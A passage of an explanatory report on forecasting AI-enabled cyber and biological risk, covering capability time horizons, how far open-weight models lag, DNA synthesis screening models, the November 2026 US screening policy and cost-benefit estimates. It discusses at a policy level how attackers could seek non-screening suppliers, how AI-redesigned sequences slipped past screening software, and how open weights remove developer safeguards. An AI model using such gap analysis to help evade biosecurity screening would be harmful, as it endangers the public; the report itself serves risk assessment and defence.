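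Rapid growth also makes assessments become outdated quickly. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, the horizon grows more than fourfold in a year. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

### Why biology has no such trend line

The formula needs a series of results on one scale. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has one for cybersecurity, measured in time horizons. For biology and chemistry, the report compares models with experts. Models first matched the experts on open-ended questions in 2024 and later exceeded them by up to 60%. There is no obvious way to forecast a date from this lead, because nobody knows how large it must be before novices using the models would succeed in a laboratory, or whether any lead would be enough.

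The success rate of novices in a laboratory would be better to track. But only one large public trial has measured it, and a single measurement can't show a trend. A second trial of the same size would detect only a large change, because the first trial's estimate was so imprecise.

Human working time is also a worse measure of difficulty for laboratory tasks than for cyber tasks. A cyber task that takes an expert 20 hours usually involves 20 hours of thinking and typing. A laboratory task may take three weeks because cells need that long to grow. The wait doesn't make the task harder, and a chatbot can't shorten it.

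According to one forecast published in the second half of 2025, AI could already help experts obtain and use known biological weapons. The forecast was that AI would give novices the same help by late 2025, help experts develop novel weapons by late 2026, and help novices develop them by early 2028. The late-2025 date agreed with OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known threats.

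The forecaster had few biological results on which to base the late-2026 date, so they used METR's series for software tasks. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubled every four months, the leading models would reach 8 hours at that success rate around April 2026. Reaching 8 hours at an 80% success rate would take two more doublings, until December 2026. The forecaster assumed that a model with that horizon could also give experts substantial help with new biological research.

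The software half of this forecast has held up. By the summer of 2026, even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, although the uncertainty was wide. The biological half can't be scored because nobody appears to have repeated Active Site's trial with later models. Models may have crossed the threshold for novices in 2026 without anyone recording it, or they may not have crossed it yet.

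The threshold for experts has the same problem. SecureBio's biologists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts real but limited help, and whether that meets the threshold depends on what "help" means. GovAI's condition, a gain of 10 percentage points in a specified trial, is much easier to check, though someone would still have to run the trial.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The first two dates are often months apart, because the most capable models have so far been closed. Researchers measure the open-weight lag by finding how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight model.

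Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and lists its successive results in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also compares general scores. AISI and, more recently, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, give figures for cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a further estimate from CAISI, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports one from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser.

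| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | Tests in April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of software tasks | 4.4 months |
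| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The newest estimate of the general lag is therefore about three months, and the newest estimate of the cyber lag is six to seven months. AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so its July figure suggested that the gap was narrowing. The October figure is at the top of AISI's July range. Either the gap has stopped narrowing or the two sets of tests differ, and it's too early to say which.

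Estimates of the lag can differ even for a single model. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier on short cyber tasks, but did worse than one released seven months earlier on a cyber range. CAISI estimated that the model was eight months behind overall. The table has no figures for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other capabilities.

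Mozilla also estimated that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and the horizon of closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then take the lead. This forecast is doubtful because it extrapolates from two fitted lines. CAISI's series for cyber capability, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, shows Chinese models improving since early 2025 but staying consistently behind American ones. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

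### From first sighting to preparation period

AISI calls the lag a preparation time. After a closed model shows a capability, defenders can repair their systems before an open-weight model matches it, ideally with the closed model's help. In the example above, a closed model reaches a 40-hour horizon in November 2027. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would follow between March and June 2028.

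The usable period is shorter than the lag because evaluators must first test the closed model and publish their findings. The capability must also show up in a test. If AISI had not built Zero Energy, it would have learned much less about how far the newest models had moved beyond "The Last Ones".

Four to seven months is enough time to install overdue updates or take old systems offline, but not to pass a law. A measure that takes years to introduce, such as the staged US policy on DNA synthesis screening, has to begin before anyone has seen the capability it guards against, so it must be based on a forecast, with all the uncertainty shown in the table of dates above.

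The lag in months also implies a gap in ability. Lyptus found that open models were 5.7 months behind on cyber tasks. This matches its estimate of the recent doubling time, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. If progress sped up and the lag in months stayed the same, open models would fall further behind in ability, but defenders would have no extra time.

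### The case for slower diffusion

Few people can run the best open-weight models. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware, and Mozilla lists a setup with 64 or more specialised chips. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that runs on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. A well-funded group might therefore have a capability after four months, and a person with a home computer after twelve. Renting a server narrows that difference, but it costs money and involves a company that might notice misuse.

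Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight, close to CAISI's. However, people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some hosts may run the models badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

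Attackers then have to put the capability to use. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's list of remaining obstacles, which includes getting into a network, avoiding or outpacing its security team, and overcoming the developer's safeguards and monitoring. The last obstacle largely disappears for open-weight models.

Autumn 2026 provided an early test of how long the last step takes. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls arguing in early autumn that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that little had visibly changed even though its weights had been public for over a month. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws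 in widely used software followed in October. Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it.

Disclosures are an ambiguous sign, because people often disclose a flaw to get it fixed. But the time between a patch and an attack is also shrinking. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox patches into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit a website set up for the attack, which Lambert uses to show why finding a flaw is only one step towards harm.

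By early December, news reports had described AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. The reports don't establish which models the attackers used or whether the attacks would have failed without them. They still make it hard to argue that the third date is years away for cyberattacks in general, though it may be for attacks that disable critical infrastructure. There is no similar evidence that the third date has arrived for biology.

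### Evidence about AI progress in general

Forecasters of general AI progress also use cyber results, because a long attack requires planning, persistence and recovery from mistakes. On Zero Energy, the models did something close to research. AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, says they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. Anyone who expected AI to remain unable to do this for years has reason to revise that view.

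But cybersecurity is an unusually favourable field for AI. The work is all digital, a program can check whether an attack succeeded, and a model can try again at once. Companies can train models on thousands of such tasks. Few other jobs share all these features, so fast progress on a narrow suite of tasks may not extend to most other work. Alongside the latest cyber comparison, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went within six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But they also report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate that work.

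An example with invented numbers shows how much a narrow result should change a forecast. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most office work within five years. If it will, they think there is a 90% chance that a model would have solved a test like Zero Energy by now. If it won't, they put that chance at 60%, since AI could be strong in cybersecurity and weak elsewhere. After seeing the test solved, they should raise their forecast for office work from 50% to 60%. The result would be much stronger evidence if success in cybersecurity were unlikely without broad ability.

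The biology results are mostly relevant to physical work. Models that outscored virologists on written tests barely helped novices in Active Site's laboratory study, which suggests that jobs involving hands and equipment will change later than test scores imply. That gap may also close. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. Working out what went wrong in a half-built cupboard is closer to the help those novices needed than answering a virology question is, although a person still has to do the physical work.

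## Predicting what DNA synthesis screening would achieve

DNA synthesis screening doesn't depend on AI companies, so it can still stop someone who uses an open-weight model without safeguards. On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research funding and takes full effect in October 2027. There is no record of past attacks to use in predicting what such a rule will prevent. In a simple model with illustrative inputs, screening blocks 65% of attempts, or only 24% if attackers seek out suppliers that don't screen.

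### From order to refusal

To screen an order, a DNA supplier first uses software to compare the sequence with databases of genetic material from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and flag close matches. The supplier also checks the customer, which can include looking up publications, employers and sanctions lists, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. If the software flags an order, a person examines the match and finds out what the customer wants the DNA for. The supplier then fills the order, refuses it or reports the customer to the authorities.

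Nearly all flagged orders come from legitimate customers. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, one of them from an attacker, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the rest. About 1,000 orders then need a closer look, and at most one of them is malicious. Refusing them all would block orders from people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests, so the supplier has to use customer checks and human review to distinguish attackers from legitimate customers.

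Companies worked out these steps before governments did. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first companies to screen, tried out matching software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed an automatic check against a preselected list, without human analysis. It would have been faster and cheaper, but critics considered it less effective, and the companies dropped the proposal within months.

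Most screening is still voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, DNA synthesis executive Jason Gammack asks Congress for enforceable rules. He argues that suppliers that screen bear the cost and sometimes turn away revenue, while a competitor that skips the checks may win the order.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in its owner's laboratory. The owner doesn't send sequences to a supplier, so the manufacturer has to check the customer when it sells the machine, and the machine has to check each sequence before making it. US government guidance, summarised in ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, recommends both. (ASPR is the part of the US health department that prepares for emergencies.)

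Few laboratories have these machines today, but IFP expects them to spread and to make longer sequences. It says cryptographic methods could allow screening even on a machine with no internet connection, and that building this in now would be far easier than modifying thousands of machines later. IFP also says nobody works full-time on the problem.

### From resemblance to function

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but related organisms share much of their DNA, so a harmless sequence can look like part of a dangerous one. A 2004 US law made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, and defined it to include any virus with at least 85% of the same gene sequence. Epstein and colleagues report that DNA manufacturers worried about this definition, which arguably included the virus used to vaccinate people against smallpox.

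A sequence can also be dangerous without resembling anything on a list. A test of function would check what the sequence does, for example whether it makes an organism more toxic or better at causing disease. In 2009, companies were already debating whether to try this.

The US framework of 2024, which the new policy replaces, planned the change in two stages. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would first check sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the chemical units of DNA) against lists of controlled agents. From 13 October 2026, they would check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for any known to contribute to toxicity or disease, even if they came from an unlisted agent. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't issued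 its promised guidance on applying the new test.

A sequence's function is harder to judge than its resemblance to other sequences, because a gene's effect can depend on the organism that carries it. An industry consortium has sorted over 1.1 million sequences by risk, so suppliers can look up what biologists already know about them. For a newly designed sequence, a supplier has to predict the function, and IFP says AI models are getting better at this.

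### A three-factor model

A simple estimate of what screening achieves multiplies three factors:

Share of attempts blocked = share that need ordered DNA × chance that the order goes to a supplier that screens × chance that the screening catches it

With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, screening would block 65% of attempts. If attackers look for suppliers that don't screen and the second value falls from 0.8 to 0.3, it would block 24%.

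Better software can't make up for that loss. In the second case, perfect detection would raise the share blocked only from 24% to 27%, because most orders never go through the software. IFP also puts coverage first, noting that people are sometimes drawn to screening because it is an interesting technical problem, and that the most interesting problems aren't necessarily the most urgent.

The first factor is disputed. IFP says almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch (Wang 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*). Benchtop machines without built-in screening would also lower this factor. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the share blocked would fall from 65% to 43%.

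A new rule would also have a smaller effect than the model's result, because many suppliers already screen. Suppose an attacker's order has a 50% chance of going to a screening supplier before the rule and an 80% chance after it. The rule would then reduce the share of attempts that get through from about 60% to 35%, a drop of about two-fifths. In Righetti's AI scenario, this would reduce the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.1% to about 0.65%, assuming that his estimate of the obstacles outside the laboratory already accounts for today's screening.

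Nobody knows the current value of the middle factor. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 DNA suppliers, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it.

### Do 80% of suppliers have to screen?

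An IFP essay claims that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. Its writers work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. They based the figure partly on a model they built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, which follows an attacker step by step. The attacker may give up before ordering anything. Otherwise, they choose a supplier, either at random or because they know it doesn't screen. If a supplier refuses the order, it may report them. An attacker who is still free and willing can try again.

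The essay doesn't list the probabilities behind these steps, but a smaller model with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. As before, screening catches 90% of the orders it examines. After each refusal, half of the attackers give up or get arrested, and the other half try another supplier at random. If 80% of suppliers screen, an order has a 72% chance of refusal, so 36% of attackers stop after their first order. Another 36% try again, and 36% of those stop after the second order. The total share of attackers who stop is 0.36 + 0.36² + 0.36³ + ..., or about 56%. Since only 90% of attempts need ordered DNA, screening stops about 51% of all attempts.

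| Suppliers that screen | Share stopped, one order each | Share stopped, with repeat orders | With repeat orders, if half the attackers know who doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 20% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| 60% | 49% | 33% | 17% |
| 80% | 65% | 51% | 25% |
| 100% | 81% | 74% | 74% |

The column for repeat orders supports part of IFP's claim. Going from 10% to 20% coverage achieves little, because a refused customer soon finds another supplier, and each further step adds more than the last. IFP finds that the benefits rise quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. But the table shows no abrupt change at 80%, and IFP describes the figure in a footnote as "more of a target than a threshold".

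The last column supports a different view. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single poorly regulated supplier could defeat the system for everyone. If half the attackers know which suppliers don't screen, increasing coverage from 80% to 100% triples the share stopped, because those attackers can avoid screening until every supplier does it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what attackers can find out about who screens. IFP accepts this, and one of its conditions for success is that attackers are unsure which suppliers screen.

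The case for 80% also relies on deterrence. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars were equipped. If a fifth of would-be attackers gave up for a similar reason before placing an order, the share of attackers stopped at 80% coverage would rise from 65% to 70% in the simple model.

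The comparison with car theft is limited because car thieves steal repeatedly for money, so a higher risk of arrest makes theft less profitable. Someone who plans a single attack and expects to be caught or killed afterwards may care less about that risk. But Righetti estimates that only a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would last three months. If so, many might give up after one refused order, whether or not they fear arrest.

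Laws in the largest markets wouldn't be enough to reach the 80% target. The United States has 25% of gene-length suppliers, China 33% and the EU 11%, for a total of 69%. Even if all three required screening and every supplier there complied, about a third of the suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen. The number of companies that screen can also be a misleading measure, because a few large suppliers may fill most orders while an attacker looks for a small one. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 80% target the day after the US policy appeared, with 2030 as the deadline.

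### What the surveyed experts expected

In the 2025 expert survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.25% in a scenario with highly capable AI. That estimate fell to 0.4% with both a legal duty to screen DNA orders and safeguards on AI models, close to the baseline estimate of 0.3%.

In the experts' forecast, the two measures together removed about two-thirds of the risk, or nearly nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. But the forecast is for the combination, so it doesn't separate out screening's contribution. If the two measures worked independently, the forecast would fit screening removing 65% of the risk and the AI safeguards removing 9% of what was left, but it would also fit screening removing 24% and the safeguards removing 58% of what was left.

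Screening and AI safeguards may also stop some of the same people. Someone who gives up because a model refuses to help never orders DNA, so screening cannot stop them. Adding screening would therefore prevent fewer attacks if AI safeguards were already strong, and more if those safeguards failed or attackers used an open-weight model.

To separate the effects of screening and AI safeguards, a survey would have to collect four estimates: one with no added protection, one with screening alone, one with AI safeguards alone and one with both. It would also have to specify the screening rule. The fall to 0.4% assumes that every supplier is legally required to screen orders, which is much stronger than the new US policy, so it is not a forecast of what that policy will achieve.

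### AI-designed sequences

Design tools can propose a protein that differs from a known one but might do the same job. Software that looks for resemblance to the known protein may miss it. In October 2025, *Science* published a study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences passed screening software in computer tests. According to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the software's makers released fixes before the paper came out, and the researchers hadn't shown that the designs would be dangerous.

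IFP says that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way didn't reliably keep their function in laboratory tests. It therefore doesn't consider AI-designed sequences the most urgent problem, especially while some suppliers do no screening, but it expects that margin of safety to shrink. Hindustan Times describes an August 2026 study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

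In the three-factor model, this problem lowers the detection rate. Suppose software catches 90% of ordinary dangerous sequences but only 50% of redesigned ones. If one attacker in ten uses a redesigned sequence, the average detection rate falls to 86% and the share of attempts blocked falls from 65% to 62%. If all attackers use redesigned sequences, the share blocked falls to 36%. An update that raised detection of redesigned sequences to 85% would then raise the share blocked to 61%, provided suppliers installed it.

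A published detection rate can also mislead, because only sequences that still work matter for security. If software catches 70 of 100 redesigned sequences in a computer test, the 30 it missed may all work, or none of them may. A fair comparison before and after an update would therefore use the same sequences, estimate which ones still work, and count false alarms, because software that flags nearly everything would also have a high detection rate.

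### The US policy of November 2026

The new policy is the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) An executive order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework, and the new policy came 15 months late.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the policy's main rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify customers, report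 flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers only had to declare that they screened orders, and independent tests later found that some suppliers that had declared this missed too much. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and test both the tools and the suppliers. Order records may also help deter misuse, because investigators could trace an order years after the supplier filled it.

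New benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Wang notes that machines already in laboratories are exempt. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer exchanges or buy-backs for old machines but doesn't require them to.

Recipients of federal money who violate the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their staff buy, although Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects this to create a lot of work for their biosafety officers.

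The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary screening to verification, but says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". A future administration could also change or withdraw the policy, as happened to the 2024 framework.

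### Private buyers

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. By one estimate, a quarter of US research on human pathogens receives no federal money. That estimate describes legitimate research, though. A lone attacker would almost certainly be a private buyer, whom the rule would affect only if their chosen supplier also screens private customers. NTI says that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but nothing requires it. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

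Certification may also conflict with IFP's condition that attackers shouldn't know who screens. Researchers have to be told which suppliers they may use, and IFP warns that a public list of suppliers that screen would also reveal which ones don't. Some uncertified suppliers may screen voluntarily, so attackers would still be somewhat uncertain. A law that covered every supplier would largely avoid the conflict, at least within the United States.

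The policy could still have effects well beyond federal grants. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) estimate in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. They argue that US requirements could reduce risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP knows of a German supplier that bought a better screening tool after the 2024 framework because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. But a rule limited to federally funded buyers gives suppliers less reason to change than a rule for the whole market.

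Two bipartisan bills would go further. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and would give NIST a place to test biosecurity tools. The House bill is H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the combined bill early in the term that begins in January 2027. It wants the law to apply to every supplier, every reseller and every maker of benchtop DNA synthesizers, with binding rules within a year and a review every two years.

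### Other countries

| Jurisdiction | Position | Who would have to screen | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded researchers | NIST tests; buyers can lose funding |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | None comparable to the US funding rule |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | National audits; fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue |
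| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill, stalled | Private suppliers | Regulators would decide the details |
| China | No national rule | Nobody | Some large suppliers follow an industry standard |

The table is based on Mehta and Hopkins, except for the US row. They expect the EU to adopt its law in 2027. Unlike NSTM-6, the law would cover private buyers, but its effect would depend on how thoroughly each member state audits suppliers. The UK named mandatory screening a priority in its 2025 biological security strategy, according to IFP, but does not yet require it by law.

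China matters most for global coverage because it has the most suppliers. Large companies there, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and say they follow its screening standard. ChinaTalk argues that the US and China should discuss screening in their AI talks, because screening places little burden on AI developers and neither government has a strong reason to oppose it.

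Common standards would help even among countries that already screen. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that companies have developed their own lists of dangerous sequences, so one supplier may accept an order that another refuses. Each supplier also sees only its own orders, but IFP reports early work on a clearinghouse that would let companies combine information about suspicious purchases.

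### Data that would show whether screening works

Attacks are so rare that their absence will provide almost no evidence that screening works. IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, even though screening was only voluntary for most of the past two decades.

The number of reports to the FBI is also hard to interpret. It could fall because screening deters attackers, because suppliers have stopped noticing them, or because honest customers have learned to explain their orders better. The figures would help only if investigators recorded the outcome of each report.

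Test orders are more informative. In a red-team test, authorized testers place orders that screening should catch and record what the suppliers do. IFP says a 2025 test and several unpublished ones found screening inadequate across the industry, although specialists disputed the 2025 test's method. Such tests can measure the last two factors in the model, but only if the testers choose suppliers the way an attacker would. Sending orders to random suppliers measures average coverage, which could be close to 0.8 even if a determined buyer had only a 0.3 chance of encountering a supplier that screens.

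Even if suppliers catch all of 30 test orders, the true detection rate could be as low as about 90%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at least 99% would take about 300 orders without a miss. Testers would also need to repeat the tests after major software updates and include harmless AI-designed sequences that resemble the difficult cases. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without validated measurement methods, a legal duty to screen could create paperwork but add little security.

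The US timetable means that NIST or an independent body could measure the policy's effect directly by testing a sample of suppliers before October 2027 and retesting them a year later. If certified suppliers improved and the others didn't, the policy would be a likely cause, though suppliers that seek certification may have planned to improve anyway. Testers should also record how many legitimate orders suppliers delay or refuse, and whether private customers face the same checks as federally funded ones. Publishing totals, but not the names of suppliers that failed, would let outsiders judge the policy without showing attackers which suppliers to use.

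## Weighing the costs and benefits

A rule that reduces risk can still cost more than it is worth, so an analyst has to express prevented deaths, money and delayed research in the same unit to compare them. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates that mandatory DNA screening in the EU would cost about €660 million a year and prevent about €4.1 billion of harm. But the result depends heavily on the assumed likelihood and severity of a human-caused pandemic. Under less alarming but still defensible assumptions, the costs exceed the benefits.

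### From deaths to dollars

Governments put a monetary value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is based on small reductions in risk across many people rather than the worth of any particular person's life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. On average, one fewer person would die, and the total payment of $8.75 million would be the value of a statistical life.

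GovAI values each death at $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. In its AI scenario, lone attackers cause 12,000 more expected deaths a year than at baseline. The added harm is therefore 12,000 × $8.75 million, or $105 billion a year, which GovAI rounds to $100 billion, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion.

The number of deaths is much less certain than the price. Multiplying the model's central values instead of using the simulation's medians doubles the estimate of added harm to $210 billion, and using the lower attempt rate in the report's appendix cuts it to $3.5 billion. Using an American price for deaths worldwide is also debatable. It treats all lives equally, but governments of poorer countries usually can't spend that much to prevent a death.

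GovAI's dollar figure leaves out illness, lost output and missed schooling. RAND Europe includes illness and economic losses, and measures health in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of illness as less than a year of good health. It also includes the research that would be lost if a disaster turned the public against biotechnology.

### The break-even calculation

The baseline in GovAI's model is 2,000 expected deaths a year. A measure that cut this by 10% would prevent 200 of these deaths, a benefit worth $1.75 billion a year worldwide, so it would be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

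Often nobody knows how much a measure would reduce the risk. An analyst can then work backwards from the cost:

Reduction needed = yearly cost ÷ (expected deaths per year × value of statistical life)

A measure that costs $175 million a year has to reduce the baseline risk by 1% to break even. In the AI scenario, with 14,000 expected deaths a year, a 0.14% reduction is enough. Judging whether a measure meets such a threshold is easier than estimating its exact effect.

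### What DNA screening costs

The software is the cheapest part, since free tools can check sequences quickly. Checking customers takes staff time. IFP cites a study in which a human check cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so a human check on every order would add 7% to 20% to the price, and an AI-assisted check would add less than 2%. Suppliers can also spread the cost of one check over a customer's later orders.

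A legal duty brings further costs. RAND Europe compares three policies for the EU: voluntary guidance, a condition attached to EU research funding, and a law that covers everyone. The table shows its yearly averages over ten years, in millions of euros.

| | Voluntary | Funding condition | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public administration and enforcement | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Paperwork for researchers | 17 | 34 | 69 |
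| Screening by suppliers | 8 | 37 | 270 |
| Lost or delayed research | 1 | 51 | 310 |
| **Total cost** | **38** | **140** | **660** |
| **Harm prevented** | **180** | **920** | **4,100** |
| Share of attacks stopped | 1% | 6% | 35% |

(The study's summary gives the mandatory policy's average net benefit as €4.6 billion a year, but its tables show that this is the estimate for 2036. The ten-year average is €3.5 billion.)

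Nearly half the cost of the mandatory policy comes from lost or delayed research. RAND Europe expects suppliers to flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders and to release 95% to 99% of those after review. If a supplier gets 100,000 orders, flags 2% and releases 97% of the flagged ones, it reviews 2,000 orders and refuses 60. The reviews cost €200,000 at RAND Europe's figure of €100 each, and the refusals cost another €60,000 at €1,000 of lost value each.

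The larger loss comes from orders that researchers never place because screening makes DNA more expensive, discourages them or drives their work abroad. RAND Europe estimates that 0.6% of orders are lost this way. In the example, that is 600 orders and €600,000, ten times the loss from wrongly refused orders. Reducing false alarms would therefore help less than making the process quick and predictable.

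Some of these figures are probably too high. RAND Europe calls its figure of €100 per review conservative and notes that some companies report about $20. It also estimates that the policy would raise the total cost of ordering synthetic DNA by about 20%, but DNA usually makes up less than 1% of a research budget.

According to IFP, a UK study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, and a net gain of £150 million a year. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) expect broadly similar results in the United States. But RAND Europe adapted its model from the UK one, so the two studies are not independent. Sentinel Bio, whose staff wrote the IFP essay, also helped fund RAND's study.

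### National and global benefits

A supplier pays for screening, but almost all the protection goes to other people. The same is true of countries. An epidemic that starts with DNA from an EU supplier could kill people anywhere, and the EU has only about 5.5% of the world's population.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In RAND Europe's model, a mandatory policy stops 35% of attacks, and most of the rest succeed with DNA from foreign suppliers. The EU has 11% of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA. If 11% of attackers would otherwise order there, the policy would prevent about 4% of attacks worldwide. With GovAI's estimates of deaths from lone attackers, that is worth:

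| Expected deaths per year | To the whole world | To the EU alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (baseline) | $670 million | $37 million |
| 14,000 (AI scenario) | $4.7 billion | $260 million |

At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, the policy costs about $760 million a year. At baseline, the global benefits roughly equal the cost. In the AI scenario, they are six times the cost, but the EU still loses money because most of the people the policy protects live elsewhere. A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens could therefore reject a policy that is clearly worthwhile for the world as a whole.

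Other countries might follow the EU's example, or international suppliers might apply EU rules to all their customers. RAND Europe estimates that this would raise the EU's own benefits by about half, to €6.1 billion a year, at no extra cost to the EU. RAND Europe considers this scenario plausible but does not forecast it.

RAND Europe finds a large gain for the EU even without such imitation. Its estimate covers accidents as well as attacks, and accidents account for over two-fifths of the harm prevented. It also starts from a much larger expected loss, most of it from very rare events.

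### How extreme epidemics drive the result

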